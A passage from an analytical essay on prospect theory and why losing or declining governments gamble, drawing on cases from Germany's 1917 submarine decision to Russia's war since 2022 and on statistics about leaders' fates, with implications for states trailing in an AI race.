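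In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) asked Dutch members of parliament to choose between lotteries. The members departed from expected utility theory in broadly the way prospect theory predicts. The sample was small, as samples of national politicians usually are, but together with the work of Sheffer and colleagues, the study makes it hard to argue that election or political experience removes the effect. However, most of the politicians in these studies were legislators, and very few people have ever had to decide on war or peace.

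Losses may also change how people reach a decision. The dissertation *Gains and losses in the eyes of the beholder* describes a foreign-policy experiment with American participants, repeated in mainland China. A computer recorded what information participants looked at before choosing. Those facing gains were more likely than those facing losses to examine each option as a whole and to let its strengths make up for its weaknesses.

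If officials behave in the same way, a government that believes it is losing the AI race might start by rejecting every plan that would not stop its rival, before comparing the plans' risks. Prospect theory's formulas would not account for this, because they are based on the assumption that people weigh all the outcomes of every option.

### Which reference point a government will adopt

In the earlier example of a losing war, a government chose between a settlement worth 40 and an offensive with an even chance of ending at 60 or 20. With the 1992 parameters, it orders the offensive if its reference point is above about 50, as when it compares outcomes with its prewar position, and settles if its reference point is lower, as when it compares them with the collapse it recently feared.

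Prospect theory does not predict which of these reference points the government will adopt. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that no formal theory of framing existed. Scholars who know that a government gambled can always propose a reference point that puts it in the domain of losses, and if it had settled, they could say that it had adjusted to its position. The theory makes a testable prediction only if there is separate evidence of the reference point, such as documents written before the decision that record what officials considered normal or acceptable. Political scientists who apply the theory to historical leaders have to look for such evidence in the archives.

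The political scientist Jack Levy examined these difficulties in a 1997 article on prospect theory and international relations. According to Wikisum's *Levy*, a set of student notes on the article, people quickly adopt a new reference point after a gain but keep measuring from the old one after a loss. Two rivals could therefore both see themselves as facing losses. If one state overtakes another in AI, it may soon regard the lead as its own and see any slip as a loss, while the overtaken state may still regard the lead as rightfully its own. Each would then take risks to keep or regain it.

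A state that has trailed for decades should behave differently from one that has just lost its lead, even if the gap is the same size. The state that has long trailed may have accepted second place, and may take risks only when it expects to fall further behind. A government that has publicly promised to lead the world by a certain year could be in the domain of losses even if its position has not worsened.

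Levy also doubted that laboratory results would carry over to foreign policy. He observed that experiments usually offer a safe option, whereas in foreign policy even keeping to the present course is risky. *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy 2003) again ends with the conceptual and methodological problems of using the theory to study politics.

He also warned that psychologists had developed and tested the theory on individuals, while governments decide collectively. How a group combines its members' preferences can matter more than the preferences themselves. Suppose each of seven ministers independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring a gamble. A majority will favour it 71 percent of the time, but if any minister can veto it, it will go ahead only 3 percent of the time. Real ministers influence one another and often defer to the leader, so a cabinet might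 reproduce one person's attitude to loss. Experiments on individual politicians cannot show how a cabinet will combine its members' preferences.

Another gap in this research is bargaining between states. Levy thought prospect theory would be of little use in international relations until scholars could build it into models of how states respond to each other. A losing state's willingness to gamble depends partly on what its opponent offers, and the opponent may not know which reference point its offer has to meet.

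The largest loss in the 1992 experiment was $400, and none of the experiments with politicians put their lives at risk. Much of the predicted risk acceptance depends on diminishing sensitivity, the idea that each further unit of loss hurts less. That seems reasonable for money, but it may be wrong for a shared disaster, in which the last unit of loss is the leader's death and the state's destruction. Without diminishing sensitivity, a 5 percent chance of losing 2,000 would seem 2.2 times as bad as a certain loss of 100, instead of 1.6 times, and governments would be more cautious about unlikely catastrophes than the 1992 parameters imply.

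## Historical cases of states that gambled or held back

Experiments cannot reproduce the losses that leaders have faced in real crises, but some of those leaders left records of what they expected. The record is unusually full for Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let submarines sink without warning any ship approaching Britain, including neutral ships. Germany's leaders expected the decision to bring the United States into the war.

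### Germany's choices at the end of 1916

By late 1916 Germany had held off its enemies for more than two years, but they had more men, money and materials, and a British blockade was cutting off Germany's food and fuel. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) brings together a 1920 parliamentary inquiry and the memoirs of several men close to the decision.

The laws of naval war required a warship to stop an unarmed merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to gunfire and ramming. Germany had tried attacking without warning in 1915 and again in early 1916, and had backed down each time after protests from neutral countries, especially the United States.

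The government could continue its restricted submarine campaign, which was sinking about 400,000 tons of shipping a month. It could seek a negotiated peace through the American president, Woodrow Wilson, whom it had encouraged to mediate. Or it could lift the restrictions on its submarines.

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, wrote to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, the head of the army, on 22 December 1916 to argue for lifting the restrictions on submarine warfare. Holtzendorff (1916) calculated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. He also expected fear to deter two fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million. Together these losses came to 39 percent of the shipping that supplied Britain, which he said would force it to sue for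 peace. He estimated that a restricted campaign would cut that shipping by only about 18 percent.

Holtzendorff claimed that success was certain if the campaign began by 1 February. He expected poor harvests in North America to soon force Britain to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up more ships. He accepted that the campaign would lead to a break with the United States, arguing that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships and that American money could not replace sunk tonnage. He had consulted leading figures in finance, trade, farming and industry. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* describes the result as a guarantee of success by slide rule.

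Others were less sure. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, recalled that the navy had said in 1915 that Britain would give in after six weeks, and in 1916 after six months at most. On 9 January he told the emperor that nobody could prove the campaign would succeed or that it would fail, and that failure would bring the worst possible end to the war. General Erich Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, hoped a shortage of ships would make Britain accept a tolerable peace, but he did not expect to force it to surrender.

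Germany's leaders agreed more closely about what would happen without the submarine campaign. Ludendorff later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. An Austrian diplomat reported that the Germans thought the alliance could not fight on after 1917 with any prospect of success. When Bethmann asked what would become of Germany if the admirals were wrong, the naval staff replied by asking where he expected to be in the autumn if he had not used the submarines. Goemans and Fey interpret this evasion as a sign that the navy knew the campaign was a last gamble.

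On 8 January Hindenburg said he expected war with America and had prepared for it. In one translation he added that the situation could not get any worse. If he meant this, he was close to the indifference to failure that makes gambling for resurrection dangerous. But other quotations of his statement lack the remark, so it is weak evidence.

### Fear of revolution and the missing settlement

Goemans and Fey argue that a modest peace frightened Germany's rulers almost as much as defeat. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament before the war, and the conservative elite refused to share power with them. It hoped to repay workers for their sacrifices with land and money taken from defeated enemies. A peace without such gains would have meant higher taxes and, many officials feared, revolution. British ministers could reward their people by extending the vote. They were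 already working on this, and a 1918 law more than doubled the electorate.

Britain also refused to offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. On 19 December the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full restitution and reparation. He blamed the war on Prussia's military caste and wanted to destroy its power. British leaders knew that Germany would reject these terms and that an unrestricted submarine campaign might follow, but they accepted that risk because they expected to win eventually.

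This account explains why Germany's rulers demanded so much in exchange for peace, but it does not show that they passed up a settlement that would have been better for the country. Bethmann wrote that he could see no acceptable peace on offer. If he was right, the alternative to gambling was slow defeat, and a leader who cared only about Germany might have gambled too.

Germany had made a public peace offer in December. *The German "Peace Offer" (December 5, 1916)* (1916) shows that the offer's planners assumed the enemy would refuse and take the blame for continuing the war. Wilson's mediation was a more serious possibility, and six of the seven members of the 1920 inquiry concluded that it could have led to peace talks. On 4 January Bethmann drafted a telegram allowing his ambassador to tell Wilson Germany's main terms in confidence, but he never sent it. Three days later Germany sent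 a reply meant to gain time, and the army command had struck out a pledge about restoring Belgium. By the time Wilson renewed his offer in late January, some submarines had already sailed.

Karl Helfferich, the vice-chancellor, had opposed the campaign, but he did not think it had destroyed a real chance of peace. He believed Wilson would never have pressed Britain and France hard enough to produce terms Germany could accept.

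### Why Germany held back in 1916 and gambled in 1917

The emperor had refused the same campaign on 4 March 1916, when he sided with Bethmann against the army and the navy. Fear of revolution alone cannot explain the change, because Germany's rulers felt it in both years.

Germany postponed its gamble on unrestricted submarine warfare when its position worsened in August 1916. Romania had just joined the enemy, and the army command had no troops to spare if the campaign provoked more neutral countries into the war. By January 1917 Germany had defeated Romania, so its leaders felt able to face a new enemy and approved the campaign. A state may need some spare strength before it can gamble, so it is not always most likely to gamble when it is weakest.

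The navy had also built more submarines. In October 1916 the Centre Party, which held the deciding votes in parliament, agreed to back the submarine campaign whenever Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked for it. On 8 January 1917 the military leaders decided to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann resisted. He gave way the next day in a meeting that lasted about half an hour.

Bethmann's memoir illustrates the problem in Downs and Rocke's model, in which citizens know less than their leader. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had publicised submarine warfare in a newspaper interview in December 1914, and many Germans came to believe that it would win the war. Bethmann thought the navy had too few submarines but could not say so publicly without telling Britain. Hidden information was only part of the problem, because parliament left the decision to the generals even after Bethmann explained his reasons to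 a parliamentary committee in 1916.

Goemans and Fey reject the commitment problem as an explanation. They argue that Germany's demands in December were mainly for gains that could reward its people, and that it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though this would have made Germany harder to defend in future. The army's removal of the pledge on Belgium weakens their argument somewhat. Holtzendorff also warned that Germany would otherwise be unable to secure its future as a world power, which suggests fear of decline.

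The domestic explanation still fits best because it accounts for the kind of peace the leaders demanded. But anyone who believed Holtzendorff's figures would have expected the campaign to produce the best outcome on average, so their support for it was a mistake about the odds. Gambling for resurrection describes only those who shared Bethmann's doubts.

For several months the submarines met or exceeded the promised rate of sinkings. Britain survived by sending merchant ships in protected convoys and making other adjustments. The United States entered the war on 6 April 1917. Goemans and Fey suggest that the campaign was part of a series of growing gambles, from German efforts to stir up revolution in Russia to the offensives of 1918. After the first of those offensives failed, Germany launched four more and lost soldiers it could not replace.

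### Japan and the oil embargo

In the summer of 1941, before Japan was at war with the United States, its leaders expected the country to grow weaker every month. *Japan's Decision for War*, by Morton, traces how they came to attack. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 without winning. On 25 July its troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The next day President Franklin Roosevelt's order freezing Japanese assets took effect.

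Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, most of it from the United States, and could no longer pay for it. Roosevelt seems to have wanted to let some shipments through, but American officials refused every licence application. He learned of the refusals in August and let the embargo stand.

Japan's leaders made grim forecasts themselves. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the board that planned the war economy, expected the embargo to make the country collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the United States.

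Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, also doubted that Japan could win a long war. In a January 1941 letter quoted by Defense Media Network, he warned that Japan would have to dictate peace terms in the White House to be certain of victory.

Japan could accept the American conditions, which included withdrawing from China and Indochina. It could endure the embargo and hope that events in Europe would improve its position. Or it could seize the East Indies and fight whoever tried to stop it. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, sought a compromise and proposed meeting Roosevelt in person. The Americans replied that the two governments would first have to settle their differences.

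Konoye resigned in October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him. In November Tojo said he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

One option for Japan's military planners was to take Malaya first and bypass the American-held Philippines, which might have delayed American entry into the war. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines could then cut Japan's supply line, and it preferred to begin the advance there. The army objected that this would give the Allies time to strengthen their defences further south. The two services compromised on simultaneous attacks against Malaya and the Philippines, despite the danger of spreading their forces too thinly. The choice of plan therefore reflected rivalry between the services as well as a judgement about risk.

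Japan's leaders discussed war mainly in terms of the country's future rather than their own. The closing window of opportunity and the expected decline make this case a better example of preventive attack than of gambling for resurrection.

Unusually, the United States had caused much of Japan's decline and could have reversed it by selling oil again. But Japan faced a commitment problem. It would still have depended on American goodwill for every later shipment, and if it had accepted the terms, it would have had no guarantee that Washington wouldn't use that dependence to demand more.

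The psychology of losses probably contributed too. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's privy council, said that giving in would sacrifice everything Japan had gained since its wars with China and Russia decades earlier. He was comparing a settlement with the empire at its largest. A government that compared it with Japan's position before 1937 might have found withdrawal from China easier to accept.

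There is less evidence that personal survival drove the choice. Konoye left office peacefully, although opponents of the army had reason to fear for their lives, since officers had murdered several senior politicians in the 1930s. Goemans and Fey suggest that their model may explain Japan's decision, but they do not examine what Japanese leaders expected to happen to them personally if they settled.

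In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) blames both sides for misjudging each other. The Americans overestimated how well sanctions would deter Japan and underestimated its leaders' fear and sense of honour. The Japanese underestimated how united and determined Americans would be once attacked.

An embargo on AI chips would put less immediate pressure on a trailing state than an oil embargo, unless the state believed that its rival was about to reach a decisive advantage. Chips already in a data centre keep working for years, whereas ships burn their oil, so the state would fall behind more gradually.

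### Soviet missiles in Cuba

Germany and Japan had risked defeat, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev risked nuclear war in 1962 when he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The United States could hit the Soviet Union with far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union could use against the United States. Khrushchev could have accepted this inferiority while his country built more long-range missiles, but that would have taken years. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba seemed a quicker and cheaper way to narrow the gap, and he also wanted to protect the island from an American invasion.

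Nikita Khrushchev seems to have expected the Soviet missiles in Cuba to be ready before the Americans found them. He also seems to have expected President John F. Kennedy to tolerate them, as Moscow had tolerated American missiles in Turkey. If so, he may have thought the average outcome was good. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October 1962, before the work was complete.

Haas (2001), in *Prospect theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, tried to reconstruct the benefits, costs and probabilities that Khrushchev and Kennedy attached to their main options before each decision. Haas used formal models to work out what a leader maximising expected utility would have done, then asked whether that theory or prospect theory better explained the actual choice. The study found that both leaders' most important decisions fitted prospect theory's prediction of excessive risk-taking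 in the domain of losses.

Kennedy led the stronger state, but Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to weaken a position he already regarded as his own, so he too could see himself as losing. A leading state may therefore accept serious risks when a trailing state tries to catch up suddenly.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, preferring a humiliating settlement to a growing danger of nuclear war. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey. The secrecy protected Kennedy at home but left Khrushchev with less to show his supporters. His colleagues removed him from office two years later, and the crisis was one of the failures they held against him.

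Prospect theory is consistent with the Soviet withdrawal of missiles from Cuba. Suppose that keeping the missiles there carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and had no other downside. Someone comparing expected losses would keep them only if withdrawal were more than 33 percent as bad as nuclear war. Under prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the threshold is about 30 percent. Anyone who considers nuclear war far worse than humiliation would therefore withdraw under either theory, so the withdrawal doesn't help us choose between them.

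The Cuban missile crisis suggests that fear of a shared disaster can restrain a leader once the danger becomes obvious. But Khrushchev had less control than he needed. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Accidents or subordinates acting without orders may prevent a leader who gambles from stopping in time, even if he intended to.

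### Soviet restraint in the 1980s

Two decades later the Soviet Union was falling behind in computing, on which new weapons increasingly depended. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff until 1984, thought the country could not match American arms without an economic revolution. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Effective defences might have allowed the United States to attack first and survive Soviet retaliation.

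The Soviet Union could have attacked before the American missile shield was ready, copied it at great expense, or added enough missiles to overwhelm it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, instead chose arms control and retrenchment, a reduction in foreign commitments. In 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and by February 1989 Soviet forces had left Afghanistan.

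The Soviet Union had little to gain from a preventive attack. Attacking would have brought nuclear retaliation, while waiting was unlikely to leave it defenceless. The American missile shield was many years away, and Soviet scientists advised that decoys and additional warheads could defeat it at much lower cost. Soviet economic decline was serious but gradual. This case supports James Fearon's view that a state with a technological lead may still face the threat of nuclear retaliation.

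Domestic politics also favoured restraint. Nobody blamed Gorbachev for the technological gap, and he wanted to move resources from the military to his reforms. That fits the expectation that a blameless successor will settle more readily than the leader who created the problem. Yet Hindenburg and Ludendorff took over Germany's army in August 1916 and soon pressed for a gamble. The difference may be that Gorbachev thought a settlement would help him save the Soviet system, while Germany's rulers thought a modest peace would destroy theirs.

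Soviet restraint was incomplete. The government secretly ran a large biological weapons programme that violated a treaty it had signed, and an accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system that would let a small crew order nuclear retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A state can avoid attacking its rival and still take serious risks with dangerous technology, especially when secrecy hides those risks from the public.

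Gorbachev's domestic reforms were themselves a high-variance choice. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and he lost office, but this failure did not destroy the country's rivals, as a nuclear war could have.

### Fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, examined the risk of a shared disaster more extreme than nuclear war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might cause nitrogen in the air to fuse and set off a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked the calculations and concluded that this would not happen, because the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it. Later calculations by Teller and two colleagues supported his conclusion.

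In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's work in Chicago, said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. The figure is therefore better evidence of the risk Compton remembered being willing to accept than of the risk scientists believed they were taking.

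Compton's limit was 100,000 times lower than the one in the earlier one-step calculation, where a state with enmity of 0.5 and a 30 percent chance of victory would deploy a dangerous technology unless the risk of disaster exceeded 30 percent. With the same chance of victory, a state would set a limit as low as Compton's only if its enmity were about 0.00001.

Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He was explaining himself after the Allies had won, and a president who thought Germany was close to a bomb might have chosen differently. Nobody had to choose, because Bethe's calculations early in the project removed the conflict between safety and speed.

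A programme that begins as a response to a rival may continue after the rival is no longer a threat. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Allied investigators had found by late 1944 that Germany was far from having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the United States completed the Trinity test on 16 July. The war against Japan still gave the government a reason to continue, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project because the German threat had disappeared.

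The scientists were right to trust their calculations on this occasion, but nuclear physicists could make large mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium, and the hydrogen bomb tested in Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. An estimate of three in a million means little if the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much higher.

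### Russia's war since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to classify because Russian leaders' private records remain closed. President Vladimir Putin described Ukraine's growing ties with NATO as a threat to Russia's existence, which suggests a preventive attack. He also treated Ukraine as something Russia had wrongly lost, which would put him in the domain of losses. But the first Russian advance on Kyiv appears to have relied on Ukrainian resistance collapsing quickly. If Putin expected an easy victory, he misjudged the odds rather than knowingly taking a desperate risk.

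Putin's decisions after Russia's first defeats in Ukraine are a better test of whether leaders facing losses take more risks. In September 2022, after Ukrainian forces broke through in the Kharkiv region, he called up 300,000 reservists and then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, which made a compromise harder. But in November he accepted the loss of the city of Kherson without using nuclear weapons, despite his earlier threats.

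This behaviour could come from a leader who would escalate to avoid admitting defeat but would not risk a shared disaster, or equally from one who still expected to win a long war with conventional forces. Scholars cannot tell which explanation is right without better evidence of what he thought would happen if he settled.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

In *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, the political scientist Rose McDermott (1998) used cases to test whether prospect theory could explain American foreign policy. She examined President Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and his decisions about admitting the deposed Shah to the United States. She also examined President Dwight Eisenhower's handling of the Suez crisis in 1956 and of the later crisis over an American U-2 spy plane.

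McDermott treats a leader's willingness to take risks as a response to the situation, so the same person should behave differently when facing gains and losses. Comparing decisions by the same leader helps to test this. Carter's choices about the Shah changed over time, although his personality presumably did not. In 1956 Eisenhower avoided military action both when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary and when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. These comparisons are more informative than a single gamble because they include decisions to hold back.

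The approach depends on identifying the leader's reference point without inferring it from the decision. Haas makes the assumptions clearer by reconstructing expected costs and probabilities, but historians still have to infer these from incomplete records. Memoirs are particularly unreliable. Bethmann and Ludendorff wrote theirs after Germany had lost, and each had reason to present his own part as unavoidable or to blame others.

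McDermott argues that extreme or puzzling decisions may be the most useful ones to study. Scholars can learn from them how a gamble comes about, but not how often losing governments gamble. Suppose ten of 100 losing governments gamble, and eight of those ten have leaders who fear losing office. A scholar who studied only the gamblers might conclude that fear of removal caused their decisions. But if 72 of the 90 governments that held back also had leaders who feared removal, the proportion would be 80 percent in both groups, and fear of removal would not help predict a gamble.

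The problem is worse for disasters that would affect everyone. Historians can study the Cuban missile crisis because Khrushchev and Kennedy avoided nuclear war. If a gamble had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it. The historical record may therefore make leaders look more careful, or luckier, than they were likely to be.

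## Statistics on losing leaders and declining powers

To learn whether fear of removal makes leaders gamble, scholars have to study leaders who settled as well as those who fought on. Hein Goemans began doing this before he and Mark Fey built their model of survival in office. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) sorted governments into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. He also distinguished leaders who stayed in power after a war from those who only lost power and those who lost power and then suffered exile, imprisonment or death.

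### Why a moderate defeat can be as dangerous as a disaster

In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power, but much of the population has no access to it. The leader's repression makes enemies but is too weak to control them, so even a moderate defeat gives them a chance to overthrow and punish him. The table shows the pattern that Goemans's argument implies.

| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat |
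|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Leader loses office but retires safely | Leader loses office and may suffer punishment |
| Dictatorship | Leader stays in power by suppressing opponents | Leader loses office and suffers punishment |
| Mixed regime | Leader loses office and suffers punishment | Leader loses office and suffers punishment |

A dictator who is losing a war has good reason to settle, because he can survive a moderate defeat but not a disastrous one. The leader of a mixed regime gains nothing personally by accepting moderate terms, so he prefers to fight on in the hope of winning. Goemans found that wars with a mixed regime on the losing side last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides.

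In Goemans and Fey's basic model, losing office is equally bad however it happens, but here the severity of the punishment matters more. A democratic leader who expects to lose office after a moderate defeat may still settle, because he can return to private life.

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) applied the argument to Germany, Russia, Britain and France in the First World War. He concluded that German and Russian leaders continued a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them afterward. The risk of losing office could not by itself explain their decision.

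The statistical pattern has other possible explanations. A long, bloody war may make people want to punish their leaders, so the fate of a ruler after three years of hunger and mass death is weak evidence of what he would have suffered for settling in the first year. Several of the longest and deadliest cases also come from a single war, the First World War.

Mixed regimes are also hard to identify. Many studies identify them by middling scores on Polity, an index of how democratic governments are. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out in 2008 that coders assign some of those scores because a country has violent factional conflict. Part of any link between mixed regimes and the violent removal of leaders may therefore come from how the index is coded.

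### How leaders lose office

In a draft of *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) used a much larger dataset of 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He recorded whether each leader left office under the country's rules, as after an election defeat, or in violation of them, as in a coup, and what happened to the leader in the year after.

Only 8 percent of leaders who left office by the rules suffered exile, imprisonment or death. Among those who left against the rules, 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent were killed by their opponents. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because Goemans counts an assassination as an irregular removal, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

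Goemans then estimated how conflict affected the risk of each kind of exit separately. Defeat in a war or a lesser crisis raised a leader's risk of irregular removal but had no clear effect on the risk of leaving by the rules. A study that combined all exits would partly miss this, because defeat in a crisis had no significant effect on a leader's overall risk of losing office.

For a gamble to make sense, success also has to help the leader, and the evidence that it does is weaker. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found that victory did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office. In the 2008 draft, victory in a crisis somewhat reduced the risk of irregular removal, but victory in a war had no statistically significant effect on it. The estimate for war is very uncertain because there are few victorious wars in the data.

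However, a losing leader could avoid the extra danger that defeat brings by securing a draw, since Goemans found that draws had no significant effect on either kind of exit. This fits Goemans and Fey's result that a losing leader should aim for a tolerable outcome instead of a victory.

Leaders who started conflicts were less likely to lose office, especially by force, than leaders at peace. One reason is that a war lets a leader send dangerous officers to the front. Goemans gives the example of Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, who faced an army revolt in 1978. His soldiers chased fleeing rebels into Tanzania and started a war. When Tanzanian troops recaptured the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers, apparently mutineers who had been executed and dumped there to look like battle casualties. Amin hoped to gain from the fighting whatever its outcome, but Tanzania counter-attacked and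 drove him from power in 1979.

In a 2003 article, Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office started fewer crises. Their 2011 book, *Leaders and International Conflict*, helps explain this by distinguishing between two ways of losing office. Leaders who expect to lose an election or reach the end of a term have a safe retirement to protect and tend to avoid conflict, while those who fear a violent overthrow have more reason to fight.

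In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Alexandre Debs and Goemans (2010) built the same distinction into a model of bargaining. In their model, a leader concedes more for peace when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on his hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. They found that democratic leaders' time in office depends relatively little on how wars end, and that they fare relatively well after losing office. The model also correctly predicted which kinds of dictatorship were more often involved in war.

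All these studies can miss leaders who anticipate punishment, because a leader who expects a coup after a defeat may settle a dispute before it becomes a war and so never appear in a dataset of wars. Goemans reasoned that if leaders were very good at this, defeat would have little visible connection to violent removal, because the most vulnerable leaders would have stayed out of wars they might lose. He found a clear connection, so many leaders evidently fail to avoid such wars. But fear of punishment could still have led to many settlements that nobody has counted.

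### Leaders who take over someone else's war

Two leaders of the same country can face different risks in the same war. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he took over during it and has a political connection to the leader who began it. In her book *Peace at What Price?* (Croco 2015), she argues that a culpable leader is significantly more likely to be punished at home if he fails to win, and therefore has more reason to continue a war he is unlikely to win.

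Being free of blame for a war makes it easier for a president to end it, but he may have other reasons to keep fighting. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were both Republicans who inherited wars from Democrats. Eisenhower took office during the Korean War in January 1953 and had an armistice by July. Nixon took office during the Vietnam War in January 1969. He withdrew most American troops during his first term, but he also sent forces into Cambodia and did not reach a peace agreement until January 1973.

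Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks studied the effects of blame and regime type together in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016). They found that war outcomes affected how long culpable leaders stayed in office, both in democracies and in dictatorships whose institutions left the leader open to removal. Dictators who were hard to remove kept their jobs regardless of how the war went, even if they had started it.

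This seems to contradict Debs and Goemans's finding that democratic leaders' time in office depends little on war. Both findings could be right, because an average over all democratic leaders combines those who started a war with those who inherited it. If defeat greatly shortens the first group's time in office but barely affects the second's, the average effect will look small. Losing office also carries a milder penalty for democratic leaders, so it may matter less to them even when it is likely.

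Croco's results also favour Downs and Rocke's formal model, in which citizens have little reason to punish a blameless successor, over Goemans and Fey's, in which only the outcome matters.

Prorok's dissertation found a similar pattern among government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars around the world between 1980 and 2010. Wars under culpable leaders were less likely to end or to produce concessions, but more likely to end in an extreme outcome. Culpable leaders were also more likely than others to be punished after doing badly in the war.

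The extreme outcomes are the most direct statistical evidence that leaders with more to lose accept more variance. They do not prove that these leaders took gambles that were worse on average. A leader might refuse to compromise because he expects to win, and refusing usually leads to outright victory or defeat.

A leader who is to blame may be able to shift responsibility without leaving office. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers. They suggest that a new minister lets the leader concede without taking full responsibility. But a leader who has already decided to settle might appoint a new minister to carry out the decision, in which case the appointment would not have caused the peace.

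Even a blameless leader may be in danger if he makes peace. Sudduth (2020) argues in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that such a leader's willingness to negotiate with rebels can divide his ruling coalition. Its members have privileges to protect and are better placed than outsiders to organise a coup.

A government that has lost ground in AI under one leader may therefore find it easier to accept second place under a new one, provided he comes from a different faction and the people around him do not depend on winning the race. A successor chosen by the officials who ran the failed programme would probably not be free to change course.

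### Wars fought for domestic purposes

Goemans expects domestic fears to prolong losing wars, but Alex Weisiger doubts that they produce the worst wars. In *Logics of War* (2013), Weisiger combined statistics on two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies to ask why a few wars are so much longer and deadlier than the rest. He compared three explanations: leaders overestimate their chances, leaders fight for domestic purposes, or states fight because they fear decline and do not trust their opponents to keep a bargain.

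Weisiger found that efforts to prevent decline best explain the most destructive wars. A state that attacks for this reason tends to have ambitious aims and to keep them even when the fighting goes badly, because a modest settlement would not stop its decline. Its opponent may conclude that the attacker is incurably aggressive and demand unconditional surrender. Overconfidence usually causes shorter wars, since battles soon correct it. Wars for domestic purposes also tend to stay limited, because a leader finds it harder to keep others fighting for his benefit as losses grow.

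Weisiger's example of a war driven by domestic politics is the Falklands War. In April 1982 Argentina's military government, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, was facing an economic crisis and street protests when it seized the islands from Britain. It then rejected an American compromise that did not guarantee eventual Argentine sovereignty. British forces landed in May. When the commander of the Argentine garrison told Galtieri that the position was hopeless, Galtieri urged him to counter-attack, but the commander surrendered on 14 June. The war killed about 900 people, and other generals forced Galtieri out within days of the surrender.

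Galtieri was apparently willing to keep gambling, but he needed the cooperation of officers who would gain nothing from it. Geography also helped limit the war. Britain wanted the islands back and had no plan to invade the mainland, so the war had less room to grow than one between neighbours. The case is good evidence that subordinates can stop a leader from gambling further, but weaker evidence that wars fought for domestic political reasons must stay small.

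This restraint takes time to work. Generals can refuse to continue a war after seeing its first results, and voters can turn against it as casualties mount. If a leader deploys an unsafe AI system, disaster may follow too quickly for either to happen. A small group could also carry out the order, whereas a war requires thousands of soldiers to keep obeying. Opponents at home have more chances to intervene if the leader orders sabotage or an armed attack, particularly if he has to escalate in stages.

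### How declining great powers behave

Weisiger's finding concerns declining states that went to war, but most declining states may not do so. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which one great power overtook another in its share of the great powers' total economic output and stayed ahead for at least five years. They then examined whether the overtaken state retrenched, for example by cutting its forces, avoiding disputes or relying more on allies.

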